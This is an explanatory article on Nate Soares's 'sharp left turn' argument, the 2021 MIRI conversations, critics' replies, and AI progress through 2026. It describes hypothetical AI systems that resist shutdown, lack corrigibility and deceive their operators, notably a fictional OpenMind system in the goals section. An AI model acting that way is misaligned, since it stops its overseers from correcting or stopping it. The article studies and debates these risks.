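# Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" and the hard bits of AI alignment: the arguments and the replies

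## Soares, MIRI and the conversations of late 2021

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) when a system's abilities start to work far beyond the situations it met in training, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it breaks down. Nate Soares introduced the term in an essay in June 2022. In a second essay, in July 2022, he argued that most research plans of the time did not address the problem. Both essays are about AI alignment, a term for both an AI's pursuit of what its developers intend and the research that aims to achieve this. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are what an AI can do, whatever its goals.

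Soares worked as a software engineer before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, in 2014. He became its executive director in 2015, still held that post when he wrote the essays, and became its president in 2023. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue to a general audience that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI general enough to master new fields and therefore to be dangerous. In 2021 he put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. One of his reasons was that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. The same point prefaces a chat transcript by Yudkowsky from September 2021.

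### What training leaves open

A neural network is a very long list of numbers and a fixed recipe that uses them to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Developers feed in an example, score the output, and calculate for each number whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score. Then they shift all the numbers a little in the direction that helps, and repeat this with an enormous number of examples. This method is called gradient descent. A language model is scored on predicting the next word of a text, a game-playing system on winning, and a chatbot partly on whether human raters like its answers. Developers don't write the resulting skills by hand, and no one can tell how the network works just by looking at the numbers.

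A network's training distribution is the range of situations it is trained on. A network generalizes if it keeps working outside that range, for example if it was trained to add four-digit numbers and can also add ten-digit numbers.

Good scores in training don't show what a system is aiming at, because different aims can produce the same outputs. Suppose raters reward an assistant whenever they approve of its answer. A system that tries to tell the truth and a system that tries to win approval will behave alike as long as the raters can spot every falsehood, and gradient descent will favor neither. They will behave differently on the first question where a pleasing falsehood would go unnoticed. Ngo and Yudkowsky touched on this case in September 2021, in the first of the conversations that led to Soares's essays. Yudkowsky took it as one instance of a general rule that optimizing hard for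 one thing produces a system that pursues whatever accompanied that thing in training.

### The conversations and Soares's part in them

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs, with some shared documents and e-mails, that MIRI published almost unedited. The chats ran from 5 September 2021 to late November. Yudkowsky is in nearly all of them, talking at various times with Richard Ngo, who had recently moved to OpenAI; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC); Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Rohin Shah of DeepMind; and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*). Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, was the editor who posted the series (*2021 MIRI Conversations*). The series closed on 2 March 2022 with a public question session, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, and MIRI's *February 2022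 Newsletter* lists Soares among those answering.

Soares moderated the sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He called the breaks, picked the threads to resume, asked each man to paraphrase the other, and once warned Yudkowsky about ad hominem. In notes written between sessions, he restated points he feared had not got across, Yudkowsky's on 12 September and Ngo's on 18 September. Much of what he wrote in the logs is therefore his interpretation of what someone else thought, and he labelled it as such.

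The notes of 12 September are the closest to a first draft of the later essays. They concern plans that can steer history towards a narrow outcome, such as preventing anyone from ever building a dangerous AI. Such a plan has to survive surprises, so it must include ways of noticing obstacles and getting back on course. Its parts also have to work together. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges has lost an orange for nothing. Yudkowsky had compared well-coordinated thoughts to the photons in a laser, and Soares extended the comparison in a way Yudkowsky called a "GOOD ANALOGY". A laser that must hit a distant target has to refocus in fog and find its way around mirrors. Operators who shut an AI down are like the fog, and those who change its aims are like the mirrors, but the operators want a beam that overcomes every disturbance except the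 ones they cause. The analogy is meant to show why a powerful planner would by default lack corrigibility, which is the willingness to let its operators correct, restrict or stop it.

Soares added that the mathematics of coherent planning doesn't determine where the laser points. He also attributed to Yudkowsky the idea of an "attractor", meaning that ordinary training tends to make a system's plans coherent in the same way that it tends to make its beliefs true.

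In a few passages, Soares gave his own opinion. He thought that the AI of 2021 worked by memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns, and that this kind of AI would neither destroy the world nor save it. He admitted that OpenAI's language model GPT had surprised him and that he might be surprised again. Still, he expected a "phase shift" once systems could make deep, laser-like plans, and he thought the real alignment problems would come after it. He was putting almost none of his effort into aligning the shallow kind.

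### Must a great scientist be a dangerous agent?

Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo started from the need for what he calls a pivotal act. He expected that once the first developers reached AGI, there would be at best three months to two years before so many others had it that someone would destroy the world. In that time, somebody would have to use an AGI to do something drastic enough to stop the others. For this act, Ngo suggested having the AI make progress on alignment faster than people can.

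Ngo's case that this could be safe rests on how humans evolved. Human brains evolved in a harsh physical world, among rivals, where seeking power was an advantage. Genes carry so little information that each person has to learn nearly everything from scratch, which favours flexible, driven learners. Very little in this history selected for skill at science. A developer who trains an AI on science selects mainly for that skill, so Ngo expected an AI as good as Einstein at research to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. GPT-3, then the current version of OpenAI's model, already seemed to him to reason a fair amount while pursuing hardly any goals.

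Yudkowsky answered that the skills are not separate. A system trained to drive red cars very well, he argued, will have some ability to drive blue ones. Hard problems break up into many smaller ones, and a search for solutions will find a general way of solving them sooner than a separate trick for each. Humans evolved to chip hand-axes and outwit each other, and the same genes later enabled them to build nuclear power plants. He called what these skills share "consequentialism", meaning a search through possible actions for those that lead to a chosen result, not the ethical theory. He asked readers not to report this as his main idea, since he was dwelling on it only because Ngo doubted it.

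Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about a machine that only writes plans for imaginary situations. Ngo argued that such a planner reasons about consequences without having goals of its own. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but said it would become dangerous if someone described the real world to it as another imaginary situation, even though nothing inside it had changed. Ngo then asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system can design nanotechnology, it is lethal for it to spend even 1% of its thinking on how to kill the operators.

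He conceded that someone could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover with no goals in the world, and said that if proving a theorem could save the world, he would drop everything else for that. He insisted throughout that he was describing what happens by default, in the time available, with methods like the present ones. Ngo agreed that extremely capable systems would be hard to constrain, but wanted to know whether this would already be true of the first systems somewhat better than humans.

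Soares had suspected on 12 September that Ngo accepted the laser argument but not the next step, the claim that only laser-like plans are strong enough to save anyone. This seems right, and it matters because how much useful work a less coherent system will do depends on the particular machine, and no theorem about coherent plans can settle it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, and Ngo asked what Yudkowsky's theory had successfully predicted in advance. He thought a theory this deep should have led to insights that people could check. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions are so basic that everyone takes them for common sense (people want some things more than others, and act on what they expect), and that there are only two cases of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Neither changed the other's mind much on this point, though Ngo had said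 earlier that day that he was now far less sure how much they disagreed about AI cognition. Soares suggested that the crux was whether there would be a longish period of "pre-scary cognition" in which researchers could learn what they needed.

Ngo set out his positive view in a document of 25 September. He began by observing that AI had already met several grand challenges with systems of very limited generality. In MIRI's summary of the rest, he expected narrow AI to become superhuman in many kinds of scientific research, and had hopes for rewarding AIs only for doing well on bounded tasks.

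In a later session Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to a testable disagreement. Ngo argued that AI would outdo a "village idiot" at research before anyone built AGI. He reasoned that if the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same kind of mind, as Yudkowsky himself held, it would be odd for narrow AI to get stuck between them. Yudkowsky said he suspected it would get stuck below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction. They could not agree on how to test it. Ngo proposed comparing GPT-3's quiz answers with those of people who had studied an economics textbook for a month. Yudkowsky thought that even a model that could hold its own against an economics professor, using arguments it had read somewhere, would have shown no talent for science. That answer isn't absurd, but it ruled out using most of what language models could then do as evidence. Soares reduced the question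 to how useful the "shallow" systems would get before dangerous things happened, and Ngo and Yudkowsky left it there.

### Gradual or abrupt?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, the transition from AI of modest importance to AI that transforms the world. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had argued that it would be gradual, meaning that the world economy would double in some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This is gradual only compared with a more sudden takeoff. One of the section headings that he and Yudkowsky went through on 14 September 2021 is "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because people who expect a gradual takeoff expect AI to disrupt the economy earlier, while it is still fairly weak.

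His best argument is about incentives. Many people will pay for better AI, so before any system can do something spectacular, businesses will already be using one that does it a bit worse. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 was essentially the technology that would lead to AGI, and that it mainly needed more computing power, applied steadily over decades. Ngo supported this argument in his own sessions by saying that people fill in for whatever an AI can't yet do, which makes its effects more gradual.

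Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and that once somebody worked out how, systems able to save or destroy the world would soon follow. He did not expect the economy to give much warning, because he expected companies to add one AI skill to a business that otherwise ran on people, take the profit and stop there. In response to Ngo's argument that progress would be smooth, he said that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and he thought people imagined a smooth curve for AI only because they didn't yet know its history.

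Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In their exchange with Cotra on 20 September, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump it had been, and asked him to picture a graph of chess programs' quality over time. Yudkowsky distrusted smooth curves that people draw afterwards, since forecasters had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of winning. He conceded to Ngo that DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to world-beating, longer than he would once have guessed. Christiano and Yudkowsky's last exchange, between 19 October and 27 November, turned to near-term predictions and the origins of human intelligence and ended without agreement.

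Soares's notes of 18 September connect the two disputes. On his reading, Ngo thought Yudkowsky had never properly supported his claims that AI able to end the danger differs in kind from everything before it, and that the gap will close soon, in a world whose politics look much like today's. Soares, like Yudkowsky, expected the difference in kind, which is the point that matters most for the essays. Gradual progress alone would not refute that view, since an AI's test scores could rise smoothly even as it starts to plan around its operators. But gradual progress would give researchers time, and weaker systems to learn from. Soares therefore also needs to claim that good behaviour in those weaker systems is a poor guide to what comes later.

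### From the logs to the essays

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the last log in the series, dates from November 2021 and includes comments by Soares. MIRI summarizes its subject as why alignment generalizes less readily than capabilities. That difference became the thesis of the first essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares says there that the essay comes from a longer text he wrote with Bensinger's help. Bensinger rearranged some pieces, added connecting passages and posted the result while Soares was travelling. Soares said he was not very happy with it but let it go out because it was better than nothing. The companion essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, goes through the research plans of the time.

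Soares is pessimistic in the first essay, but he calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He counts the idea that it is extraordinarily difficult technically among his least favourite misreadings of his views. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, he argues, but people can look into their own minds in a way that they can't look into atoms. He also thinks the difficulty is more technical than moral, because working out how to aim an AGI at anything at all seems harder than choosing the target. He considers alignment worse than other sciences because humanity probably has to understand general intelligence before it has worked with AGI for long. He expects people to kill themselves by accident within a few years of having AGI unless someone carries out a pivotal act. He writes that even this added difficulty would not take away his hope.

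Soares is pessimistic because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", the parts of the problem that he thinks every workable plan must solve, and because he doesn't expect most people to see the need until it is too late. He is judging other people's research, and those researchers could answer him. He wrote the essay hoping that newcomers to the field would work on the hard bits first.

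## Would AI capabilities leap? The argument from human evolution

The first half of Soares's argument is only about abilities. He guesses that some team will one day train an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training distribution to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thinks its developers probably won't have to train it for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon using brains that had evolved for other things, without many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

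The argument treats natural selection as a training method that, like gradient descent, works in small steps. In each generation, the genes that left more descendants become a little more common. Researchers call such a search process an outer optimizer. If it produces a goal-seeking system, such as a human mind, they call that system an inner optimizer.

Soares uses the comparison against people who expect more gradual progress. They say that before a small team has such an AI, a government or some other large body will have a slightly weaker one and will use it to stop any single system from taking control of the future. Soares answers that natural selection was also continuous, yet animal capabilities rose sharply once humans appeared. With their machines, humans fly far faster and higher than any other species and carry far more weight. He acknowledges the usual replies: natural selection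 may be a clumsy optimizer, humans may not have been so far above the trend, or perhaps their whole advantage was inventing culture, and nothing that grows up inside an existing culture can repeat that. He declines to argue with any of these, and says only that disbelieving in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it. This is a gap in the essay, because the point about culture became the most detailed objection to it.

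The leap does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter and then uses the added intelligence for the next redesign. Soares thinks this could happen, but he means something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimps don't. Humans outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds. Soares expects AI to develop such intelligence because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about good thinking, and he compares this to systems sliding into a well.

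He also says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might watching AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't name the thresholds and only hopes he would recognize them. He doubts that sceptics will be persuaded in time, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available, and he admits that this is an inconvenient feature of his view.

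### Separating the claims

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and several colleagues divided the idea into claims that readers can accept or reject separately. The basic claim is that capabilities will generalize far, so that one AI does well in many fields that nobody optimized it for. The danger depends on this, since no developer is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity. They add two optional claims that make the picture worse: capabilities in different fields will all generalize at the same time, and the transition will be abrupt. Another claim is that alignment techniques that worked before will stop working during the transition. The last is that humans will fail to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find a fix.

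They also suggested how such a change could come about. An AI's abilities might spread far if it learned outside the training process, for instance by writing notes to itself and building on them, as human culture develops outside the genes and faster than they do. An abrupt change could follow if a system had been steadily improving at many things while one missing skill held them all back. Their example is situational awareness, which means understanding what it is and how its developers train and use it, and being able to plan with that knowledge.

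Krakovna later compared the sharp left turn with a more widely held account of AI risk that she and others had summarized. That account requires capabilities to generalize far and humans to fail to intervene, but the generalization need not be abrupt or simultaneous across domains. Alignment techniques need not break down altogether, though they probably have to fall short in some way with more powerful systems, for example because interpretability tools miss deceptive reasoning. Proof that progress will be smooth would therefore leave much of the case for worry intact, as it would have in the 2021 dispute. The human example proves that far-reaching generalization is possible, but it leaves open whether AI developers are likely to achieve it and whether they would do so suddenly. The dispute over evolution is mostly about whether it would be sudden.

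### What dies with an animal

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) takes up the point about culture that Soares did not pursue. Pope accepts that humans leapt ahead of other animals, but argues that the leap had one particular cause and that AI training contains nothing like it.

When an animal dies, what it learned is lost. On Pope's account, the next generation inherits only a slight shift in which genes are common. Humans, however, teach their young part of what they know, so in machine-learning terms, each generation gets better training data than the one before.

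By a rough calculation, culture gathers information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second, which Pope considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If people pass on just one part in 10,000 of what they learn, that leaves the equivalent of 120,000 updates per generation. The one part in 10,000 is a guess, and the calculation treats one brain update as equal to a whole generation of selection, though Pope thinks an update is probably worth more. Even if people passed on only one part in a million, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster.

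If this is right, human brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until people had a way to accumulate what they learned. Progress then accelerated rapidly, without requiring a sudden change in the brain.

To set up the same situation with AI, a developer would have to start a learner from scratch, let it take billions of steps, use the outcome to make one small change to the recipe, and delete the learner. Nobody does this, because it would be a terrible use of computing power. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and settle the details on small models first. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Researchers have tried giving an inner learning process 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, but others then got about the same performance after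 removing almost all of the inner process. Pope concedes that each new model also starts from scratch. But he argues that each uses so much more computing power than the last that recovering what went into the old ones would add comparatively little, so he sees no billionfold gain that someone could suddenly unlock.

He concludes that if we understand why human capabilities leapt, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and whose accident record is therefore of no use to other carmakers.

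Pope does not rule out very fast progress and sees two ways it could happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or AIs could gather new training data themselves, for example by running and analysing biological experiments far faster than human scientists can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a process orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, because humans became so versatile by learning from more and more fields, and each new field requires new data. Researchers can already experiment with early forms of both routes.

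### Do we know why humans took off?

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit called this version of evolutionary history something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals have many ways to pass things on other than through genes. Parents teach and the young imitate, mothers' hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same, which looks like a lot of machinery for copying. If animals already had such channels, it is odd that so large a gain was still available.

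Kulveit thinks it at least as plausible that the capacity to pass on knowledge already existed and something else changed. Perhaps culture became a second evolutionary process, running across many brains at once, which led to the use of fire, language and the division of labour. As a toy example, he imagines a world in which anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. Creatures there might have had ample capacity to teach each other for ages and lacked only the string, so such a world is prone to jumps. Kulveit says nobody knows whether real history was more like this or more like Pope's account, so Pope's condition that we understand the mechanism isn't met.

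One of Kulveit's readers replied that all these animal channels are far weaker than speech, and that Pope could say instead that animals don't keep improving on what they inherit from one generation to the next. That seems a fair repair, but it changes the explanation from keeping knowledge to building on it, and AI is less clearly free of that bottleneck. Kulveit's example is that a person can explain something new to GPT-4, open a fresh chat, and find that the model no longer knows it. One of Pope's readers objected that humans seem to have leapt at least twice, first when they became behaviourally modern and again with farming and everything after it, and that the start of cultural transmission can explain only the first leap.

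The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the part of the argument about AI. He thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress are the same kind of process as human culture. AIs that improve AI research resemble people who work out how to teach people, and AIs that seek out training data resemble people who prepare lessons for their children. If an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies, Mowshowitz sees no reason why research wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude. AI might automate research jobs one after another, so that the whole change took years. That would still be sharp compared with farming civilization, which lasted for millennia, and industrial civilization, which lasted for centuries.

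He also objects to the words "no evidence". If human abilities had grown evenly over millions of years, everyone would find that somewhat reassuring about AI, so the leap that actually happened must be some evidence for a leap in AI capabilities. This is correct as a point about probability, and it refutes Pope's title, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence is. The more confident someone is that Pope has the mechanism right, the less the leap itself should change their view of AI, and Kulveit's doubts are the best reason not to be very confident.

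### Generating ideas and judging them

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how developers will train AGI, but thinks Pope's account of human progress is incomplete. Science needs three things: people who generate ideas and pass them on, selection that keeps the good ideas and discards the bad, and open-ended accumulation, so that new ideas can build on the ones kept. Pope argues that humans transmit a great deal, other animals transmit very little, and language models are already like humans in this respect. This addresses only the first requirement. An AI that only generates ideas can keep up with human knowledge and add to it at the margin, as long as a person sorts the good from the bad, whereas an AI that had all three could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know.

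Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly improved at chess by playing against itself, but it had a perfect checker, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Mathematics has a perfect checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Byrnes noted that developers were already using Lean to train AI. But human mathematicians developed mathematics without it, relying on a trained sense of which ideas are plausible. The same sense works in law, military strategy and running a business, where there is no perfect checker.

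For this reason Byrnes rejects the idea of counting an AI's experiments to measure how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. Some scientists learn vastly more from each measurement than others, and many discoveries could be made from published papers that nobody has analysed well. Early in 2025 he thought that the public models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake mid-conversation, but it didn't permanently learn the correction. He expected a future system to acquire all three in every field, though probably more gradually than in a single training run. He guessed that the change might take a couple of years and that people would waste that time.

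### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes also wrote that AI hadn't yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, and joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. That stopped being true less than two years later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", so that speeds become infinite. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI also released a Lean proof. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) thought the Lean proof had received too little attention.

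In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Fewer than half came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code establishes a corollary. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers over a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

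Three more results followed on 20 November. With heavy help from AI, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up with no outside force acting on the fluid. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Both proofs have Lean versions. The third result is Alpöge's proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, and of a generalized form of it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the next day that both the statement and the proof are correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all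 175,187 files and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker, which found no errors. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the three proofs by how well people have digested them, with Euler first and the Riemann hypothesis last.

These results are strong evidence that AI can go well beyond what its developers could have taught it, since nobody knew the answers. They are weaker evidence that AI will gain abilities it wasn't trained for, as humans did when they landed on the Moon, because developers deliberately train mathematical skill. They also come from the field where Byrnes had said selection was easy. In a Lean library, each lemma that passes the checker stays available for the next one, so selection and accumulation take little extra effort, while bioengineering has nothing comparable.

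Two things suggest that the checker does not fully explain this success. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, judge that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems informally as well as formally, and more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code. Human guidance also varied a great deal. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert steering and the October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Even in Alpöge's case, Claude did most of the inventing towards the end.

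### Faster than expected, or abrupt?

Few people predicted this. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026) collected and scored this and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

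However, forecasters can be surprised even when the capability curve has no kink of the kind Soares predicts. Todd explains the errors by saying that progress had sped up around 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. It did, so the trend bent once and then climbed steeply but fairly steadily, which is hard to square with a leap like the one that separated humans from chimps. Some forecasts were also close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath in 2025, against an actual 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, against an actual 72.6%. The one bad miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

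The rise on FrontierMath from 40% to 94% within nine months looks like a jump, but scores on a fixed set of questions can mislead because they rise sharply whenever steadily growing ability passes the difficulty of most of the questions. Soares ties the sharp left turn to abilities that let an AI reshape the world, and Todd finds no large effects yet on economic output or employment. AI proving the Riemann hypothesis might be one of the thresholds Soares hoped to recognize, but he never named any, so it can't settle much either way.

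A kink could still come by the first of Pope's routes, AI speeding up AI research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of an unusually rapid takeoff. It is much less clear how much AI speeds up the research itself. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog complains that only one study seems to have timed people at work, and that the rest is self-report, which the same study found unreliable. The comment adds that the document published with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gives speed-ups from 30% to 700%. These estimates are so far apart that the kink could already have begun without anyone being able to tell.

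## Would alignment fail to follow? The argument about goals

The second half of Soares's argument is about what a newly capable AI would be trying to do. Soares expects its good behaviour to be shallow, and he argues this from the same well that he uses to explain the leap in capability. He compares the logic behind what many kinds of training teach to the rules of arithmetic, which hold whatever is being counted. But the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system uses its thinking for. Careful planning helps as much with turning a planet into diamonds as with curing a disease. Soares sees no equally strong well pulling a system's aims towards those its developers prefer.

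He also expects growth in capability to break restraints that developers have already trained in. A system that is switched off can't achieve much, so almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to avoid shutdown. A trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with that reason, and Soares thinks better reasoning will override the habit, much as someone who learns arithmetic stops making their earlier mistakes in addition.

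In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky attributes the asymmetry to feedback. Predictions based on a wrong belief fail, which exposes the error, but nothing comparable exposes a wrong goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, gives an example. Suppose a model has wrongly learned to expect answers to logarithm problems to start with the digit 2. Eventually its simulation of a bridge in a storm goes wrong, and it finds the error. Now suppose that developers trained the model to be nice and it also picked up a desire to make people depend on it. It may notice this desire, but no simulation will fail in a way that shows the desire is a mistake, and the model will judge the desire by the values it already has.

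### Shutdown training that works in games

Soares illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains AI systems in video games and simulations, and finds it easy to get them to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. It trains the systems to let characters who represent the operators remove them from a game. To teach them to have little impact on their surroundings, it trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, and they learn the right answers as readily as anything else. From these results, the team concludes that alignment was easy.

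Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that lesson carries over well because it helps with any goal. The shutdown training fails, and the system now tries to avoid shutdown and will deceive its operators if that is useful.

The example doesn't explain where the new goal would come from if the old training was working. A reviewer of the essay later suggested a mechanism. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve the intended goal. Gradient descent favours whatever scores better, and at some point that may be a more unified planner. The planner could store its goal in a different form, and could score higher even if that goal were somewhat different. The reviewer admitted to not understanding the problem well, and the account remains a sketch.

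An obvious objection is that each correction in training teaches a system both how to act effectively and what its developers want, so enough training should produce both. In his second essay, Soares has an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar raise this objection. Soares answers that many gains in ability won't come from training, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI could gain many skills this way without any correction to its aims. So the argument about goals depends heavily on the argument about the leap. If most new abilities continue to come from training that developers design, the objection still largely holds.

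### Did humans abandon fitness?

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and they can't reason about fitness. Humans can, but they didn't switch to eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they even invented contraception. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their love of good food with calculations about descendants.

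Jacob Cannell disputes that this was a failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by population, and humans outnumber a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out that way, and they haven't. Readers replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, even if they drive the species to extinction, so a large population isn't the right measure. By their standard, people who choose to have far fewer children than they could are misaligned with evolution. Cannell answered that humans are not a failure so far by any reasonable measure, and that he was comparing them with an AI that causes human extinction, which would be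 a total failure.

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace argues more broadly that natural selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever lasts, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting very long and spreading across galaxies. One reader replied that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so it's no surprise that humans want them. That reply seems right, and it removes most of the reassurance her argument might offer about AI. An AI that was very good at surviving would resemble the humans Grace describes, but its developers would have wanted something else from it.

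Soares had argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people don't care only about spreading their genes. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that is better at picking safe places with plenty of food. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms for a machine that spreads your genes as well as those atoms can, which he expects most people to find abhorrent. People love their children, he argues, but would still love them if the children swapped their genomes for silicon. He hopes the claim that humans don't maximize fitness is uncontroversial, and he separates it from the stronger claim that a future run by an AI would be bad if the AI cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness. He argues that small mismatches between goals grow when a powerful system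 optimizes hard, because two similar goals usually have very different best outcomes.

The thought experiments establish the weaker claim, that heavy selection for a result can produce minds that don't aim at it. Cannell's numbers are a reason to think such minds may still produce much of that result for a long time. How far either point applies to AI depends on how similar evolution is to training.

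### Upbringing as the better comparison

Pope thinks they are not similar enough. Genes build a brain with a system of rewards, such as pleasure at sweet tastes, and a person's values develop as that brain learns from its rewards and surroundings. Soares's comparison treats modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope instead treats each person as a new training run, so people today behave differently from their ancestors because they learned from different experiences. On this view, contraception isn't an example of a trained system changing its behaviour in a new setting. Pope concludes that evolution provides little evidence about how badly an AI's values will generalize. He thinks the way humans learn during their lives provides much more, though he adds that it's easy to be more informative than evolution. Ngo hinted at the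 comparison with human learning when he asked, in a comment on the first essay, whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence.

Byrnes accepts this correction but still defends the worry, using a thought experiment. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns, adds drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, tests the design in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the design is unchanged and each person still learns from scratch. But people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and they satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Humans had changed their surroundings and options so much that the old drives led to behaviour she couldn't have foreseen. Pope's point about fresh training runs doesn't answer this version,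 though Ev was more likely to be surprised because she stayed away for 100,000 years.

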